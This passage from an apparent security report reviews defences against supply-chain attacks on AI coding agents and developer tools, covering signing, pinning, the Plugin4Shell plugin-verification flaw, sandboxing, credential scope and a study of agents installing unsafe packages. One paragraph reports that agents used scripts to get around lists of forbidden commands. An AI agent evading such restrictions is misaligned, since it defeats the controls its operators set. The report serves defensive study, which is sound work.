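*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance in September 2026. A correct provenance record is weak evidence that a package is safe, though a missing or unexpected one is a good reason to stop an installation.

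Signatures have similar limits. They did not help in October, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious images. They could have exposed the extension swapped in Cursor's cache, but only if the user got the reference to check it against from a source the attacker did not control.

Some programmers want authors to sign packages themselves, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. In the InfoQ debate, one of them described buying an npm author's expired email domain for eight dollars, which could have given control of a package that roughly 70,000 companies use. Another programmer objected that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too, and said the distributions have a better record because fewer people can publish and there is a delay before release.

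The objection is strongest when the signing key is in the pipeline. A key on the author's device would have stopped the direct uploads to npm if npm had refused unsigned packages. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because its author could have signed the version that copied emails.

### Pinning, and a pin that four agents did not check

Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March. It would also have protected users of Nx and Cline, provided they did not move to the altered versions themselves. Pinning keeps whichever version someone chose, so the protection depends on how well they reviewed that version.

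A pin also has to identify the file, for example by checksum. A user of Cursor's marketplace who had pinned only the version number of Claude Code could still have received the altered copy.

Plugin marketplaces for coding agents pin each plugin to a fingerprint of the reviewed code, which should prevent anyone from substituting other code. But on 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version without checking that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared to be in force, even to users who installed a reviewed plugin from a trusted marketplace.

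The people who found the flaw had reported it in June. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the vendors' responses differed.

| Agent | Response by the time of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released in the program |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the tool instead of fixing it and directed users to its successor, Antigravity |

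Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker would not have needed the user to do anything. AIR Security demonstrated the flaw with its own exploits and describes no victims, so this is a vulnerability rather than another attack. The company calls it the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because a flaw in Cline's issue helper had led to an unauthorised release seven months earlier.

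AIR Security argues more persuasively that marketplaces could not fully fix the fault, because the missing check belonged in the agent. Users of an agent without the fix can reduce the risk by turning off automatic plugin updates, as Trent advises. A bad plugin can do severe damage because plugins run outside any sandbox and with all the user's permissions (Red Hat, 2026).

### Isolation, network limits and narrower credentials

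Isolation means running the agent, and whatever it installs, in a container or virtual machine that holds only what the task needs. This can leave malware with nothing valuable to find, though it doesn't prevent the malware from being installed. The Nx malware needed a GitHub token to upload anything, so the theft would have failed in a container without one.

Vyskočil and colleagues propose keeping every credential outside the agent's container. Their design treats the agent, the instructions it reads and the code it writes as untrusted. They reject lists of forbidden commands as a substitute because agents find ways around them, and they cite reports of agents that used a script to reach the functions of a banned program. Approving each command by hand is effective, but they expect most developers to give up and allow everything.

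Running the agent in a container would not have confined Nx Console or the altered Claude Code extension if the editor ran outside that container. A gateway such as LiteLLM needs its provider keys to work, so isolation can't hide them from malware in the gateway. postmark-mcp had permission to send email because that was its purpose. Vyskočil and colleagues also say that their design can't handle a compromised host or an escape from the container.

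Limiting network access to an approved list of addresses stops stolen data from being sent anywhere else. It would have blocked the server that imitated LiteLLM's address, the one that imitated Sentry, and the outgoing tunnel from Cursor users' computers. It could have stopped the Nx thefts only by blocking GitHub, and the copied emails only by blocking Postmark. GitHub is testing a network firewall for its build jobs, but InfoQ describes it as a way to log outgoing traffic and spot unusual destinations, which helps more with detection than prevention.

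Narrower permissions would have made a large difference at Amazon Q. The stolen token could write to the repository, whereas a read-only token would only have let the thief copy code that was already public. At Cline, a token meant for test releases could also publish regular ones. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes changes GitHub made in the preceding months. One prevents build jobs triggered by outsiders from writing to the shared cache, which would have blocked the route into TanStack's release and probably the one at Cline.

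Short-lived credentials help most when attackers are slow to use them. In 2025, GitHub planned to limit some npm tokens to seven days. If Cline's failed jobs show when its token was stolen, the attacker held it for at least 14 days before using it, so a seven-day token would have expired. The Nx attacker waited only two days, so a seven-day token could easily still have been valid. TanStack's credential was short-lived by design, but the attacker used it at once. Expiry limits are most useful for forgotten credentials, such as the LiteLLM master key that still worked 136 days after someone accidentally published it.

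### The same model in a different framework

An agent may also refuse an unsafe package on its own. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, by Bagmar and Saraf (2026), tested this in July 2026 by having agents set up software projects that would lead them to install unsafe packages. The researchers tested nine combinations of seven models and four agent frameworks. They counted a success only if the agent avoided or flagged the package before installing it.

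In two comparisons, they kept the model and the project the same and changed only the framework. Both involved packages from untrusted sources.

| Model | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in GitHub's Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, first test | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, second test | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they point in opposite directions, so they don't show that either framework is safer overall. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause for approval before a command runs, and the second to security advice in Copilot's general instructions. These explanations are plausible but less certain than the differences themselves, because switching frameworks changes many things at once. Copilot also ran with automatic execution turned on, so a different setting might have narrowed the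 gap.

No combination refused a package version with a published vulnerability in any of 270 runs, although the models often had information about the flaws. In a smaller test of one package, Sonnet refused in all ten runs with an instruction to check versions and in two of ten without it.

The researchers then wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks a package's name, source and version before Claude Code installs it. It caught 10 of the 11 kinds of unsafe installation they tested, and missed one that every combination of model and framework had caught unaided. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI.

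The researchers had designed the program for those tests, so its result of 10 out of 11 does not show how well it would do against new attacks. The program examines only one common installation command and would miss packages that arrive in other ways. It also addresses a different problem from the one behind most of the attacks on official tools. The altered releases of Nx, Cline and LiteLLM had the right names and came from the usual registries, and at first no public database listed them as dangerous. The program would probably have let them through, so it would complement a waiting period rather than replace one.

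### Registry checks and published guidance

Developers accidentally exposed Open VSX publish tokens in public repositories, and attackers used some of them to release malicious extensions. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, then announced in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that it would scan extensions before users could get them, shorten the default lifetime of tokens and make tokens faster to revoke.

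Scanning before publication is better than scanning afterwards, when automatic updates may already have delivered the file. But the altered Nx Console passed the automatic checks on both Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace in May 2026. The extension downloaded its credential stealer only after it started, so the stealer was not in the file the marketplaces received. No check at Open VSX could have prevented the October attack, in which the attacker replaced Claude Code inside Cursor's cache. Shorter token lifetimes address the original leaks more directly, but they would not stop a thief who acts quickly.

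OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has produced an Agentic Skills Top 10. Trent reports that the list ranks malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical, and also covers excessive permissions, weak isolation and instructions from untrusted sources. ClawHavoc and the Paperclip copies fit the first two categories, and the Paperclip skills also relied on an untrusted setup guide. The list is useful for deciding what to examine, but it doesn't measure how well any defence works. It also covers only skills, so an organisation that followed it would still need separate rules for editor updates and build pipelines.

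GitHub advises removing long-lived credentials from build pipelines and, according to InfoQ, considers this the single most effective step against credential theft. The cases largely support this advice. Stored credentials led to the malicious Nx, Cline and March LiteLLM releases, though the TanStack intruder managed without them.

### Why uninstalling is not enough

Removing a package deletes only its own files. It can't recover a stolen credential or remove what the malware put elsewhere, such as LiteLLM's background program, the login key from the altered Claude Code extension, or the startup settings that Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma wrote into projects. Phoenix Security advises users of Bitwarden's tool to check the files that run when a terminal opens.

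Mini Shai-Hulud, which included a program that could wipe a home folder, showed that the order of the response can matter. It is safer to disconnect the computer first, then promptly replace credentials from a different, trusted computer. Victims should replace every secret the malware could have read, including passwords in saved agent sessions. They should then test that each old credential has stopped working, as Cline now does. Rebuilding the computer is more reliable than searching for leftover malware, especially if the malware could fetch further code.

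An agent can help with the search, but its conclusion should not be final. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a security review, Sonnet identified the package every time, but the package's code had already run. If the agent itself may have been altered, the review should take place on another machine.

Replacing credentials does not remove access that an intruder has already created. In the cloud break-in that followed the first Nx attack, the intruder created a new administrator role, which would have remained after the original GitHub token was replaced. Victims therefore also need to check their service logs for new accounts, keys and roles.

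A victim's delay can harm other people. Datadog Security Labs reports that researchers believe the Shai-Hulud worm began with tokens that had not been replaced in the three weeks since the Nx attack. The worm used them to publish infected versions of other projects' packages. Trent describes a more recent intrusion, which Mandiant reported in September 2026, where the worm spread through about 100 of a company's internal repositories and infected a package that the company published. That package caused a second infection. A victim that releases software has to check its own recent versions, withdraw any bad ones and warn the people who installed them.
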